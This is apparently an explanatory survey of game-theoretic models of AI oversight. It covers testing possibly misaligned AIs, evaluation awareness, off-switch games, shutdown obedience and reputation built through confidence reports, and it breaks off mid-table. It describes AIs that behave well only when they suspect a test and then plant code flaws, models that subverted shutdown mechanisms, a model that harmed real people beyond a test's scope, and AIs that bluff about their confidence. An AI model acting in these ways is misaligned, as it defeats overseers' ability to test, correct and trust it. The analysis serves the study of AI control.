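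Suppose the overseer deploys the AI only if it took the good action in every test. An aligned AI always does. A misaligned AI is in much the same position as the driver, because taking the bad action too early ends the game with a payoff of 0. It cannot tell the tasks apart, so it takes the good action with the same probability $c$ in each. It passes with probability $c^N$, and its expected payoff from the real task is $R(1-c)-c$. Its expected payoff overall is therefore

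$$c^N\big[R-(R+1)c\big].$$

Setting the derivative, $NRc^{N-1}-(N+1)(R+1)c^N$, to zero gives

$$c^*=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

With $R=1$ and three tests, this is $\tfrac34\times\tfrac12=\tfrac38$. A misaligned AI then passes all three with probability $(3/8)^3$, or about 5 per cent. If the overseer's prior probability of misalignment is 50 per cent, seeing the AI pass all three tests lowers it to $0.053/(0.053+1)$, which is also about 5 per cent. The driver's problem is a version of this game with one test. The two actions in its real task are worth 4 and 1. Their difference, 3, replaces $R+1$, and the formula gives $\tfrac12\times\tfrac43=\tfrac23$.

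The next table keeps $R=1$ and the 50 per cent prior.

| Tests | Misaligned AI takes the good action | Misaligned AI passes | Misaligned, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 10% |
| 3 | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Adding tests makes a misaligned AI behave better on each task, because the task is more likely to be a test. But it also gives the AI more chances to fail, and Chen and colleagues prove that this second effect always outweighs the first. The AI never takes the good action with probability above $R/(R+1)$, because beyond that point being in use would leave it worse off. The probability that it passes every test therefore goes to zero as the number of tests grows.

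Testing helps the overseer in two ways, which Chen and colleagues call screening and disciplining. Screening exposes some misaligned AIs before deployment. Disciplining makes the misaligned AIs that pass behave well some of the time in the real task. If the AI knew which task was real, the overseer would get neither benefit.

The calculation assumes that the AI keeps to its best plan. With one test and $R=1$, an AI that reasoned in one of the two inconsistent ways would take the good action about 22 or 31 per cent of the time, instead of 25. These rates are close enough that, at least in this case, the overseer does not need to know much about the AI's decision theory.

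### When the overseer cannot commit

Chen and colleagues first assume that the overseer can commit to a fixed number of tests and a deployment rule. Without commitment, it must do what is best given its belief after the tests, as sequential rationality requires. How much it loses by being unable to commit depends on whether a misaligned AI could ever be worth deploying. The overseer gains from deploying a misaligned AI that takes the good action with probability above $1/(G+1)$. The AI gains from deployment if that probability is below $R/(R+1)$, so both can gain only if $RG>1$.

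If $RG$ is 1 or less, the overseer wants to exclude misaligned AIs and can do so without commitment. A single bad action proves that the AI is misaligned and not worth deploying. After enough good actions, the overseer is confident enough to deploy it. With $R=G=1$, a 50 per cent prior and three tests, the overseer gets 0.49 on average. It would get 0.5 if it could see the AI's type and 0 without tests.

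Commitment becomes valuable when $R$ and $G$ are larger. Suppose both are 3, again with a 50 per cent prior. A misaligned AI would tolerate taking the good action up to three-quarters of the time, and at that rate deploying it would give the overseer an expected payoff of $0.75\times3-0.25=2$. The overseer could commit to running many tests and deploying any AI that takes the good action in at least a set share of them, with that share slightly below three-quarters. A misaligned AI would behave just well enough to pass. The overseer would deploy nearly every AI and get almost $0.5\times3+0.5\times2=2.5$, compared with 1.5 from deploying only aligned ones.

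This policy requires the overseer to reject an AI whose record falls short, even though deploying it would still benefit the overseer. An overseer that cannot commit to the policy would deploy the AI anyway, but then the record would make no difference and a misaligned AI would have no reason to take the good action. In equilibrium, deploying a misaligned AI must be worth 0 to the overseer, so the AI takes the good action a quarter of the time. One test is enough to sustain this equilibrium. The overseer deploys every AI that passes and one in five of those that fail, and the misaligned AI then does best by taking the good action a quarter of the time. The overseer's payoff is 1.5. Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives the overseer more than it would get by identifying and excluding every misaligned AI.

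All of this changes if a misaligned AI would rather take the good action than not be deployed. Suppose it gets 3 from the bad action, 1 from the good action and 0 if the overseer does not deploy it. With two tests, its best choice is to take the good action every time. The overseer cannot detect the misalignment but is safe from it as long as the AI cannot tell the real task from a test.

### Random numbers of tests

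The overseer can also create uncertainty without erasing the AI's memory, by choosing the number of tests at random. An AI with perfect recall then knows how many tasks it has done but not whether the next one is real. Suppose the overseer commits to running between 0 and 9 tests, with each number equally likely. A misaligned AI takes the bad action in the first task, because each task is equally likely to be the real one and, if it waits, it might do good work in the real task. The overseer catches the AI nine times out of ten.

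This commitment is hard to keep because, when the overseer draws zero, it has to deploy an untested AI that will certainly take the bad action if it is misaligned. The overseer would do better to run one test first, but if the AI expects this, it treats the first task as a test and behaves well. The same argument then applies to the second task, and so on until the last, which the AI knows is real. Chen and colleagues conclude that, without commitment, tests are useless under perfect recall, because a misaligned AI passes every test and a clean record therefore leaves the probability of misalignment at its prior.

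That conclusion is too strong because it leaves out equilibria in which the AI randomises. Let $R=G=1$, with a prior of 50 per cent and at most one test. Suppose the overseer deploys the AI untested one-third of the time, and otherwise tests it once and deploys it if it passes. A misaligned AI takes the good action in its first task with probability 1/3, and always takes the bad action in a second task, which it knows is real.

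Neither side can gain by changing its strategy. In the first task, the misaligned AI's expected payoff is 1/3 from the bad action and $-\tfrac13+\tfrac23\times1=\tfrac13$ from the good one. The overseer gets $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(\tfrac13-\tfrac23)=\tfrac13$ from deploying immediately and $\tfrac12-\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac13$ from testing first, compared with 0 if it had no tests. A clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50 to 25 per cent. Allowing up to three tests raises the overseer's equilibrium payoff to about 0.47, close to the 0.49 it gets from three tests when the AI has no memory of them.

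The overseer gains nothing from commitment in this example because its payoff from a misaligned AI is always the opposite of the AI's. In such zero-sum games, announcing a random strategy in advance is no better than playing it in equilibrium. The unravelling argument does show that the overseer cannot sustain the scheme with ten equally likely numbers, because the scheme requires deploying an AI when one more test would be better.

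### A thousand tests of a coding assistant

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use similar models in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* to examine arguments that an AI is safe because it passed its tests. In their example, a company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 test tasks and deploys it for 10,000 real ones only if the tests reveal no security flaws. In each task, the AI can write secure code or plant a flaw. The prior probability that the AI is misaligned is 50 per cent.

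A strategic misaligned AI that could recognise tests would pass all of them and then plant flaws whenever it liked, so a clean record would not rule it out. The record would be strong evidence only against a misaligned AI that planted flaws at a fixed rate, whether or not it was being tested. At a rate of 1 per cent, for example, its chance of passing 1,000 tests would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

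If the AI cannot recognise tests, it has to plant flaws at the same rate in tests and real use. Kovařík and colleagues give a misaligned AI a payoff of 1 for each flaw in real use and 0 for each piece of secure code. If it writes secure code with probability $c$, its expected payoff is $10{,}000\,c^{1000}(1-c)$, which is greatest at $c=1000/1001$. It therefore plants a flaw in one of every 1,001 tasks on average and has about a 37 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If it passes, it plants about ten flaws in the 10,000 real uses. A clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only to about 27 per cent.

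More tests would hardly improve detection, but they would lead the AI to plant fewer flaws. With $N$ tests, the AI passes with probability $(N/(N+1))^N$, which falls towards $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, as $N$ grows, but never below it. With 10,000 tests, the AI would still pass about 37 per cent of the time, but it would then plant only one flaw on average instead of ten.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that writing secure code is worth exactly 0 to the AI, the same as not being in use. If it were worth 0.001, the AI would never plant a flaw, and at −0.01 it would plant flaws so often that it would pass only about once in 57,000 times. Nobody could know a misaligned AI's preferences that precisely, so the 37 per cent figure is not a forecast of how often such an AI would pass.

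The example also assumes that the company notices every flaw. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI that can also write subtly harmful code that the company cannot distinguish from secure code. A misaligned AI would then never write secure code, because the subtly harmful code is better for it and carries no risk. No number of tests would reveal this harm. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the simpler model that enough tests can make the harm as small as one likes.

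### When clues defeat the tests

Tests rarely match deployment perfectly, so an AI may see clues about which one it is in. Chen and colleagues show that the overseer can still screen out misaligned AIs with enough tests, provided that every clue the AI might see in real use also appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. A misaligned AI would lose from deployment unless it regularly took the bad action after at least one clue. If that clue keeps appearing in tests, the overseer will eventually catch the AI.

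Overseers may need many tests. Suppose each task gives the AI a hint, "test" or "real", which is correct 90 per cent of the time, and let $R=1$. In a series of 20 tests, a misaligned AI does best by taking the good action after "test" and the bad action after "real". It passes only if all 20 hints are correct, which happens 12 per cent of the time. If the hints are correct 99 per cent of the time, it passes 82 per cent of the time.

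More tests may not help at all if real use contains clues that never appear in tests. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chen and colleagues' model in which the AI sees either conclusive evidence of where it is or nothing. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the real task gives itself away. When it does, a misaligned AI takes the bad action. If the AI always takes the good action when it is unsure, it passes every test, and its expected payoff from deployment is

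$$\rho R-(1-\rho).$$

This is positive when $\rho$ is above $1/(R+1)$. In that case, with enough tests, the AI's best plan is to behave well until it sees proof that the task is real. In general, extra tests become uninformative when the AI sees such proof often enough to profit from deployment while behaving well whenever it is unsure.

The following table gives the probability that a misaligned AI passes every test when $R=1$ and the tests never give themselves away.

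| Tests | Real task never reveals itself | Reveals itself 30% of the time | Reveals itself 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 36% | 63% |
| 2 | 11% | 23% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 82% |
| 4 | 3% | 11% | 100% |

In the last column, adding tests makes the AI more likely to pass, because it becomes more careful when it is unsure. With four or more tests, it always passes and then takes the bad action in 60 per cent of deployments.

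Clues that appear only in tests have the opposite effect. Suppose the AI recognises each test with probability 0.9 and never mistakes the real task for a test. Seeing no clue then suggests that the task is real. With ten tests and $R=1$, a misaligned AI does best by taking the bad action whenever it sees no clue. It therefore passes only if it recognises all ten tests, which has a probability of about 35 per cent. More tests would help the overseer in this case.

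### How often do models suspect a test?

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that in 96 per cent of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

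Anthropic's assessment looked for cases where a model's suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did. An investigator used tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scored how clearly those states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the assessment found such a connection in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, all earlier models. Reading internal states matters because models do not always express their suspicions, as Anthropic noted about Mythos 5 in June 2026.

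The assumption that tests are perfectly indistinguishable from real use therefore describes current tests poorly, but these percentages do not measure how well the models can tell the two apart. A model that suspected a test as often during real use as during tests would learn nothing from its suspicion. O'Brien addresses this comparison more directly in *Evaluation Awareness* and concludes from work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic that frontier models can already distinguish evaluations from real use with high reliability.

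Even a reliable ability to recognise tests may not be enough to pass a long series of them. Suppose a misaligned AI took the good action only when it suspected a test, and did so in 96 per cent of tests, independently each time. It would pass all of 20 tests about 44 per cent of the time, but would almost never pass all of 1,000. To have an even chance of passing 1,000, it would have to recognise about 99.93 per cent of them. An AI that could reliably recognise real use would not need to recognise any tests, because it could behave well until it was sure it was in real use. To know whether more tests would help, an overseer would therefore have to measure how often the AI can recognise real use, which the 96 and 43 per cent figures do not show.

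There is some evidence that suspicion changes behaviour as the game-theoretic models predict. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated made covert harmful behaviour more common, while adding awareness made it less common. If so, tests would make a model look safer than it is. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

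A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

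Mythos 5 was trying to complete its task, and its belief that nobody real was involved removed a reason for restraint. This differs from the deceptive alignment game, where an AI that believes it is in a test behaves well in order to pass. The model's stated beliefs were also a poor predictor of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often attacked even when, asked directly about the situation, it said that an attack would harm real people.

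## When does an AI defer to a human who can switch it off?

In the testing models, a misaligned AI wants something the overseer does not. In another group of models, the AI wants only what the human wants but is unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such an AI would let the human switch it off. Earlier writers had argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

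### The off-switch game

The AI is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. Both players always get the same payoff. The AI moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of $U$. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it, for $U$, or switch the AI off, for 0.

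Suppose $U$ is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once gives 2 on average. If the AI waits and the human never errs, the human allows the action only when it is good, so the average is $0.6\times10=6$. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the human's decision depends on information that the AI lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the AI thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

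Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. If the action is good with probability $p$, waiting gives $10(p-e)$ and acting gives $10(2p-1)$. The AI therefore prefers waiting when $e$ is below $1-p$, that is, when the human would be wrong less often than the AI. The table shows how quickly the advantage of waiting disappears as the AI becomes more confident.

| AI's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
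|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

An AI that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the human ever errs. But its confidence may be misplaced. If the AI is 95 per cent sure when it should be 60 per cent sure, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time, the AI acts and gets 2 on average, when waiting would have got it 5. An AI that is too unsure also does worse, because it waits and gets 8.5 when acting would have got it 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, where the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

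They also considered a human who errs less often when more is at stake. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'(U)$ its slope. If the AI's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrides the AI's best guess. The last term is the loss the AI would expect if overrides happened at random, like lightning strikes. The first term is larger when the AI is more uncertain and when the human's decision depends more strongly on $U$. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is fairly sure what it should do and has a passenger whose decisions would depend very little on $U$, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

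The result also depends on the AI having no source of information other than the human. In the example with $p=0.6$ and 10 per cent errors, waiting gives 5, but an AI that could disable the switch, find out $U$ for itself and then decide would get 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption an important limitation of their model.

A human who sometimes errs is not a rational player, so the original game falls outside standard game theory. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) turns it into a game between rational players by letting chance choose the human's type. A rational type maximises $U$, and an "anti-rational" type minimises it. With the same numbers, the AI gets $0.6\times0.9\times10-0.4\times0.1\times10=5$ from waiting, as before. This version allows any belief about $U$ and lets the two kinds of error differ in frequency.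 If the human approved half of all bad actions but never blocked a good one, the AI would get $6-2=4$ from waiting. The calculation works even though people who make mistakes are not trying to harm themselves, because the AI's expected payoff depends only on the probability of each decision.

### The human's preferences as a message

Both versions take the AI's uncertainty as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the AI learns about the human. Chance first draws the human's type, which consists of a utility function and random errors in comparing options. The human then sends the AI a list of choices between pairs of options, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The AI uses this list to estimate the utility function, then implements a new option, keeps the status quo or defers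 to the human. If it defers, the human chooses between the new option and the status quo, and may again err. Unlike in the disclosure game, the human has the private information and the AI interprets the message.

Benavoli and colleagues impose three requirements: the AI has a belief about the human's type after every message; the human's message, the AI's action and the human's later choice are all optimal; and beliefs follow Bayes' rule after any message that some type sends. They call the result a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it is the weak version, because it does not restrict beliefs after messages that no type sends. Their main proposition covers four cases.

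| | AI certain of the human's utility | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the information gained outweighs the errors |

Deferring requires one more message than the alternatives. If each message lowers the AI's utility, this breaks the tie in the first cell, so an AI that is certain never defers, even to a human who never errs. An uncertain AI defers only if the expected gain exceeds the loss from the extra message. In the numerical example with 10 per cent errors, it would accept a loss of up to 3 to ask. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise an AI for communicating with them.

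Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 error-prone choices from it and worked out the AI's best decision using four estimation methods. The AI sometimes deferred under the three methods that tracked uncertainty, at least approximately. It never deferred under the fourth, which kept only the most likely utility function. This result was certain in advance, because deferring to an error-prone human is never optimal for an AI with a single estimate. The simulations therefore illustrate the proposition but do not test it on real systems. The researchers recommend against estimating preferences with models that give no measure of uncertainty, and they cite neural networks as an example. However, their objection applies to single estimates, and neural networks can also produce probabilities.

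The equilibrium concept has almost no effect on these results. In the main proposition, each type of human can send only one message, so requiring that message to be optimal changes nothing. Unrestricted off-path beliefs don't matter either. If the human makes random errors, any list of choices can occur, so every message is on path. If the human never errs, contradictory lists are off path, but no human can send one. The AI therefore only has to compare three expected payoffs, as in the original game.

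The concept matters more once the human can choose what to send to the AI. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the human then does best by being honest, because the AI is trying to help. They note one exception, in which a human who mistakenly prefers the worse option may want to mislead the AI into choosing it.

Even without errors, and even when both players want the same thing, honesty is not the only equilibrium. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the action is worth 10 or −10, asking the human to decide lowers both payoffs by 5, but the human can first send the word "good" or "bad" without lowering them. If the human is honest, the AI acts only after "good", and both get 6 on average. In a worse equilibrium, the human always sends "good", and the AI would still give the action a 0.6 probability of being good even after "bad". The AI then acts whatever it hears, for an average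 of 2, and the human cannot improve on this by changing the message. Consistency allows the AI's belief, since the human might send "bad" by mistake equally often whether the action is good or bad.

### Forced choices and shutdown instructions

A later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), keeps these results and adds two complications. One concerns people with competing goals. Someone who cares about both cost and quality may find two options incomparable and, if forced to choose, may put more weight on cost one day and on quality the next. Their answers then contradict each other, and an AI that assumes a single utility function will treat them as errors. If it also ignores its own uncertainty, it stops deferring to a person who has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose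 letting people answer that neither option is better. Developers usually don't allow this answer when they collect the comparisons used to train language models.

The other addition is an explicit instruction to shut down or stay on, which the AI may disobey by blocking a shutdown or causing one. Suppose that obeying adds 10 to the AI's payoff, and each task it could finish by staying on adds 3. The AI obeys a shutdown instruction if three tasks are left, worth 9, but blocks the shutdown if four are left, worth 12. Any finite bonus for obeying is too small if enough tasks remain. With an infinite bonus, every obedient option would have the same infinite value, so the AI could not choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues instead rank the goals, so that the AI compares options by obedience first and uses the value of the tasks only to break ties.

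This solves the problem by building in obedience directly, whereas in the off-switch game deference came from uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to give a real system such a ranking. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, than in the user's prompt.

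When obedience is uncertain, a strict ranking would also make the AI give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of missing a shutdown instruction by even one in a billion. Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with a rule against killing, which might stop an AI from ever driving a car, but they consider a shutdown instruction clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty.

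### When the AI knows something the human does not

So far, the human has known everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have information the other lacks. In its example, a human wants to delete some files and is running version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The AI has obtained code that works only on version 1.0 (legacy code) or only on version 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely. The human knows only the version, and the AI knows only the type of code. If the code is not run, both get 0. Otherwise, both get the payoff shown here.

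| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. A human with version 1.0 expects $(3-5)/2=-1$ from running the code and switches the AI off. A human with version 2.0 expects $(-1+5)/2=2$ and lets it run. The average payoff is 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only with modern code. Running legacy code then gives an average payoff of $(3-1)/2=1$. The human allows modern code on version 2.0 and blocks it on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 7/4, the highest any pair of strategies can achieve. So an AI that shares the human's goals and faces a perfectly rational human sometimes bypasses the off switch.

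Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication, because a human who knows the AI's strategy can infer from a request that the code is modern. Here, the human would make the same decisions without that inference. The AI bypasses the human because, with legacy code, the human would make the wrong decision on both versions. If the AI could tell the human which code it had, it could always wait, and they would get 2 on average. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that some optimal plan has the AI always wait if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that some optimal plan has it never wait if the AI knows everything the human knows.

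Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. A variant of the example has three equally likely versions and two types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the AI always to wait, for an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the full number, always waiting gives an average of 7/6, but running code A immediately and waiting only with code B gives 4/3. A human who sees the full number allows the code on version 1.1 and blocks it on version 1.0, even without knowing which code it is. Both decisions are right for code B and wrong for code A. Running code A immediately still loses 2 on version 1.1, but it gains 1 on version 1.0, where the human would have blocked it.

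Benavoli and colleagues reply that the AI and the human decide differently because they have different beliefs, and suggest analysing them as a coalition. But both sides in these examples start with the same prior and want the same outcome, so a coalition would have no disagreement to settle. The AI and the human only lack a way to share what they know. An overseer therefore cannot treat every bypass of the off switch as proof of misalignment.

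### Why the best shared plan needs no special beliefs

Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies with the highest payoff and leave perfect Bayesian equilibria to future work. Requiring such an equilibrium would not lower the highest payoff that a joint plan can achieve, because some sequential equilibrium achieves it in any finite game with shared payoffs, a common prior and perfect recall. The proof uses trembles, which are small probabilities that players choose actions by mistake.

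Require both players to make every move with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Among the strategies that meet this condition, choose a pair $\sigma^\varepsilon$ that maximises the shared payoff. Play reaches every information set, so Bayes' rule determines all beliefs. Now suppose that at some information set $H$ the player to move could gain by changing its plan from there on. Under perfect recall, the change would affect play only after $H$, so

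$$\text{gain in the whole game}=P_{\sigma^\varepsilon}(H)\times\text{gain from }H\text{ onward}.$$

Both factors are positive, so the shared payoff would rise. But $\sigma^\varepsilon$ already gives the highest payoff possible, so no such gain exists. The strategies are therefore optimal at every information set, given the minimum probabilities.

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these strategies and beliefs converges to a sequential equilibrium, as in the proof that sequential equilibria exist. Its strategies achieve the full maximum, because adding trembles to the best unrestricted plan lowers the payoff by an amount that also shrinks to zero.

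The equation fails without perfect recall, because if the absent-minded driver changes his plan at one exit, he also changes what he does at the other. Without a common prior, the players may maximise different expectations even if they want the same thing. For example, the AI may think an action is 95 per cent likely to be good while the human thinks 60 per cent. The proof also doesn't rule out worse equilibria, such as the one in which the human always sends "good". A designer who wants the best plan has to choose it and make sure the human knows what the AI will do.

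### When goals conflict

The proof fails once goals differ, because a change that benefits the AI may harm the human. Suppose that in the first example the AI also gets a private bonus $b$ whenever the action goes ahead. Acting gives it $2+b$, and waiting for a human who never errs gives it $0.6(10+b)$. The AI therefore waits if $b$ is below 10, so it still defers when the conflict of interest is small. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, this threshold falls to about 7.

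With a bonus of 12 and a human who never errs, the AI gets 14 from acting and 13.2 from waiting, so it bypasses the human, whose average payoff falls from 6 to 2. The human could threaten to retire any AI that does this. Retirement would lower the AI's payoff by 5 and the human's by 1, so an AI that believed the threat would wait, because acting would give it only 9. But once the AI has acted, retiring it would only reduce the human's payoff further, so a sequentially rational human would not carry out the threat. The human would have to commit to it in advance, and commitment was unnecessary when both wanted the same thing. Off-path beliefs also matter again, because a human who sees an unexpected request has to form a belief about what kind of AI would make it.

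Uncertainty does not make an AI defer if the AI has its own goal and regards that goal as settled, because it then learns nothing from the human's decision about what it should want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that such an agent counts human override as a loss. The off-switch result reverses this only if the agent's uncertainty about its objective is well founded and the agent correctly models humans as a source of information about that objective. A designer therefore has to get one part of the AI's goal right, making it care about what the human wants, before uncertainty can make it defer.

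Competing AIs also don't always defer more to a more reliable overseer. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two AIs that can each choose between two actions or ask a human to choose for them. In one case, the AIs don't know whether they are in a game where each has a best action regardless of what the other does, or one where their interests are opposed, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs about which game it is, an AI asks the human more often as the human becomes less rational. A likely reason is that when both AIs randomise, each one's probabilities have to leave the other indifferent between its options, so an AI need not ask more often when the human's advice is better.

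## Can an overseer rely on what an AI reports about itself?

Before delegating a task, an overseer often has little evidence except the AI's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed. A single report is weak evidence because an unreliable AI that wants the work can pool with reliable ones by sending the same report. If they interact repeatedly, the overseer can check earlier reports against results, which gives the AI a reason to protect its record.

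### How a small doubt creates a reputation

Economists first studied reputation in Reinhard Selten's chain-store game. A monopolist faces potential competitors one at a time, and each has seen everything that happened before. A competitor who stays out gets 0 and leaves the monopolist with its full profit of more than 1. If a competitor enters, the monopolist can share the market, which gives the competitor 1/2 and the monopolist 0, or fight, which gives the competitor −1/2 and the monopolist −1. Backward induction implies that the monopolist never fights, even though it seems sensible to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest. The monopolist shares the market with the last competitor because nobody is left to scare off. Fighting the second-to-last competitor would then achieve nothing, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first, so every competitor enters.

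*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small probability that the monopolist is "strong", meaning it prefers fighting to sharing. A weak monopolist can then imitate a strong one. Suppose this probability is 0.1 and there are 100 competitors. In the paper's sequential equilibrium, the first 97 stay out because even a weak monopolist would fight them, or very probably would. The 98th enters. A weak monopolist now fights with probability 1/3, so the total probability of a fight is $0.1+0.9\times\tfrac13=0.4$, and entering is worth $0.6\times\tfrac12-0.4\times\tfrac12=0.1$. If the monopolist does fight, the probability that it is strong rises to $0.1/0.4=0.25$, which leaves the next competitor indifferent between entering and staying out. With 200 competitors, the first 197 would stay out, because entering can be worth the risk only for the last three.

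This equilibrium relies on what the other competitors would believe after a move that should never happen. Both types of monopolist would fight an early competitor, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the others should believe if the monopolist shares the market instead. Kreps and Wilson assume that the others would be certain the monopolist was weak, and call this choice "somewhat arbitrary". In this example, any belief that puts the probability of a strong monopolist below 1/16 also works. Forward induction supports Kreps and Wilson's choice, since a strong monopolist would lose by sharing.

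In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), Milgrom and Roberts found the same pattern when competitors are unsure how the firm behaves rather than what it wants. Their competitors think there is a small chance that the firm follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Milgrom and Roberts define a player's reputation as the beliefs about its unknown characteristics that others use to predict its behaviour. In Selten's version, competitors have no such doubts, so they expect the firm to share the market no matter how often they have seen it fight.

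The same logic applies to giving information. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an agent with uncertain motives becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and sometimes benefits from choosing to "cash in on his reputation". For example, if future trust is worth 10 to a misaligned AI, the AI would pass up a deception worth 5 but not one worth 20. A good record on minor tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave when much more is at stake.

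### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI that reports how confident it is. In each of two rounds, an overseer has a task worth 1. The overseer can do it alone, which always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.5, or pay the AI a fee of 0.1 to try. The AI succeeds at 85 per cent of easy tasks and 15 per cent of hard ones. It privately learns which kind the task is, then reports high or low confidence. These numbers come from the paper's experiment. Delegating an easy task gives the overseer 0.75 on average, which is 0.25 more than doing it alone. Delegating a hard one gives 0.05, which is 0.45 less. The overseer should therefore delegate only if the task is at least 1.8 times as likely to be easy as hard.

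The overseer doesn't know how able the AI is or whether it is honest. An able AI finds 80 per cent of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20 per cent easy. An honest AI always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees, which it receives even if it fails. The overseer sees how well the AI does on a task only after delegating it, so an AI can avoid being judged on a task by reporting low confidence.

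Suppose the overseer initially thinks the AI is equally likely to be honest or strategic and, independently, equally likely to be able or less able. The AI reports high confidence and then fails. Let $x$ be the probability that a strategic AI bluffs, meaning that it reports high confidence on a hard task, and assume that it reports easy tasks truthfully. The four types produce a high report followed by a failure with these probabilities:

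| | Able | Less able |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 |
| Strategic | 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.85$x$ = 0.12 + 0.17$x$ | 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.85$x$ = 0.03 + 0.68$x$ |

All four types were equally likely at the start, so we can apply Bayes' rule by rescaling these numbers to add up to 1. If strategic AIs always bluff ($x=1$), the total is 1.15, and the probability that the AI is honest falls to 0.15/1.15, or 13 per cent. If they never bluff ($x=0$), it stays at 50 per cent. The next table adds a third case, in which strategic AIs reverse their reports and the AI fails after reporting low confidence.

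| What the overseer expects of strategic AIs | Report | Honest / able, after the report | Honest / able, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
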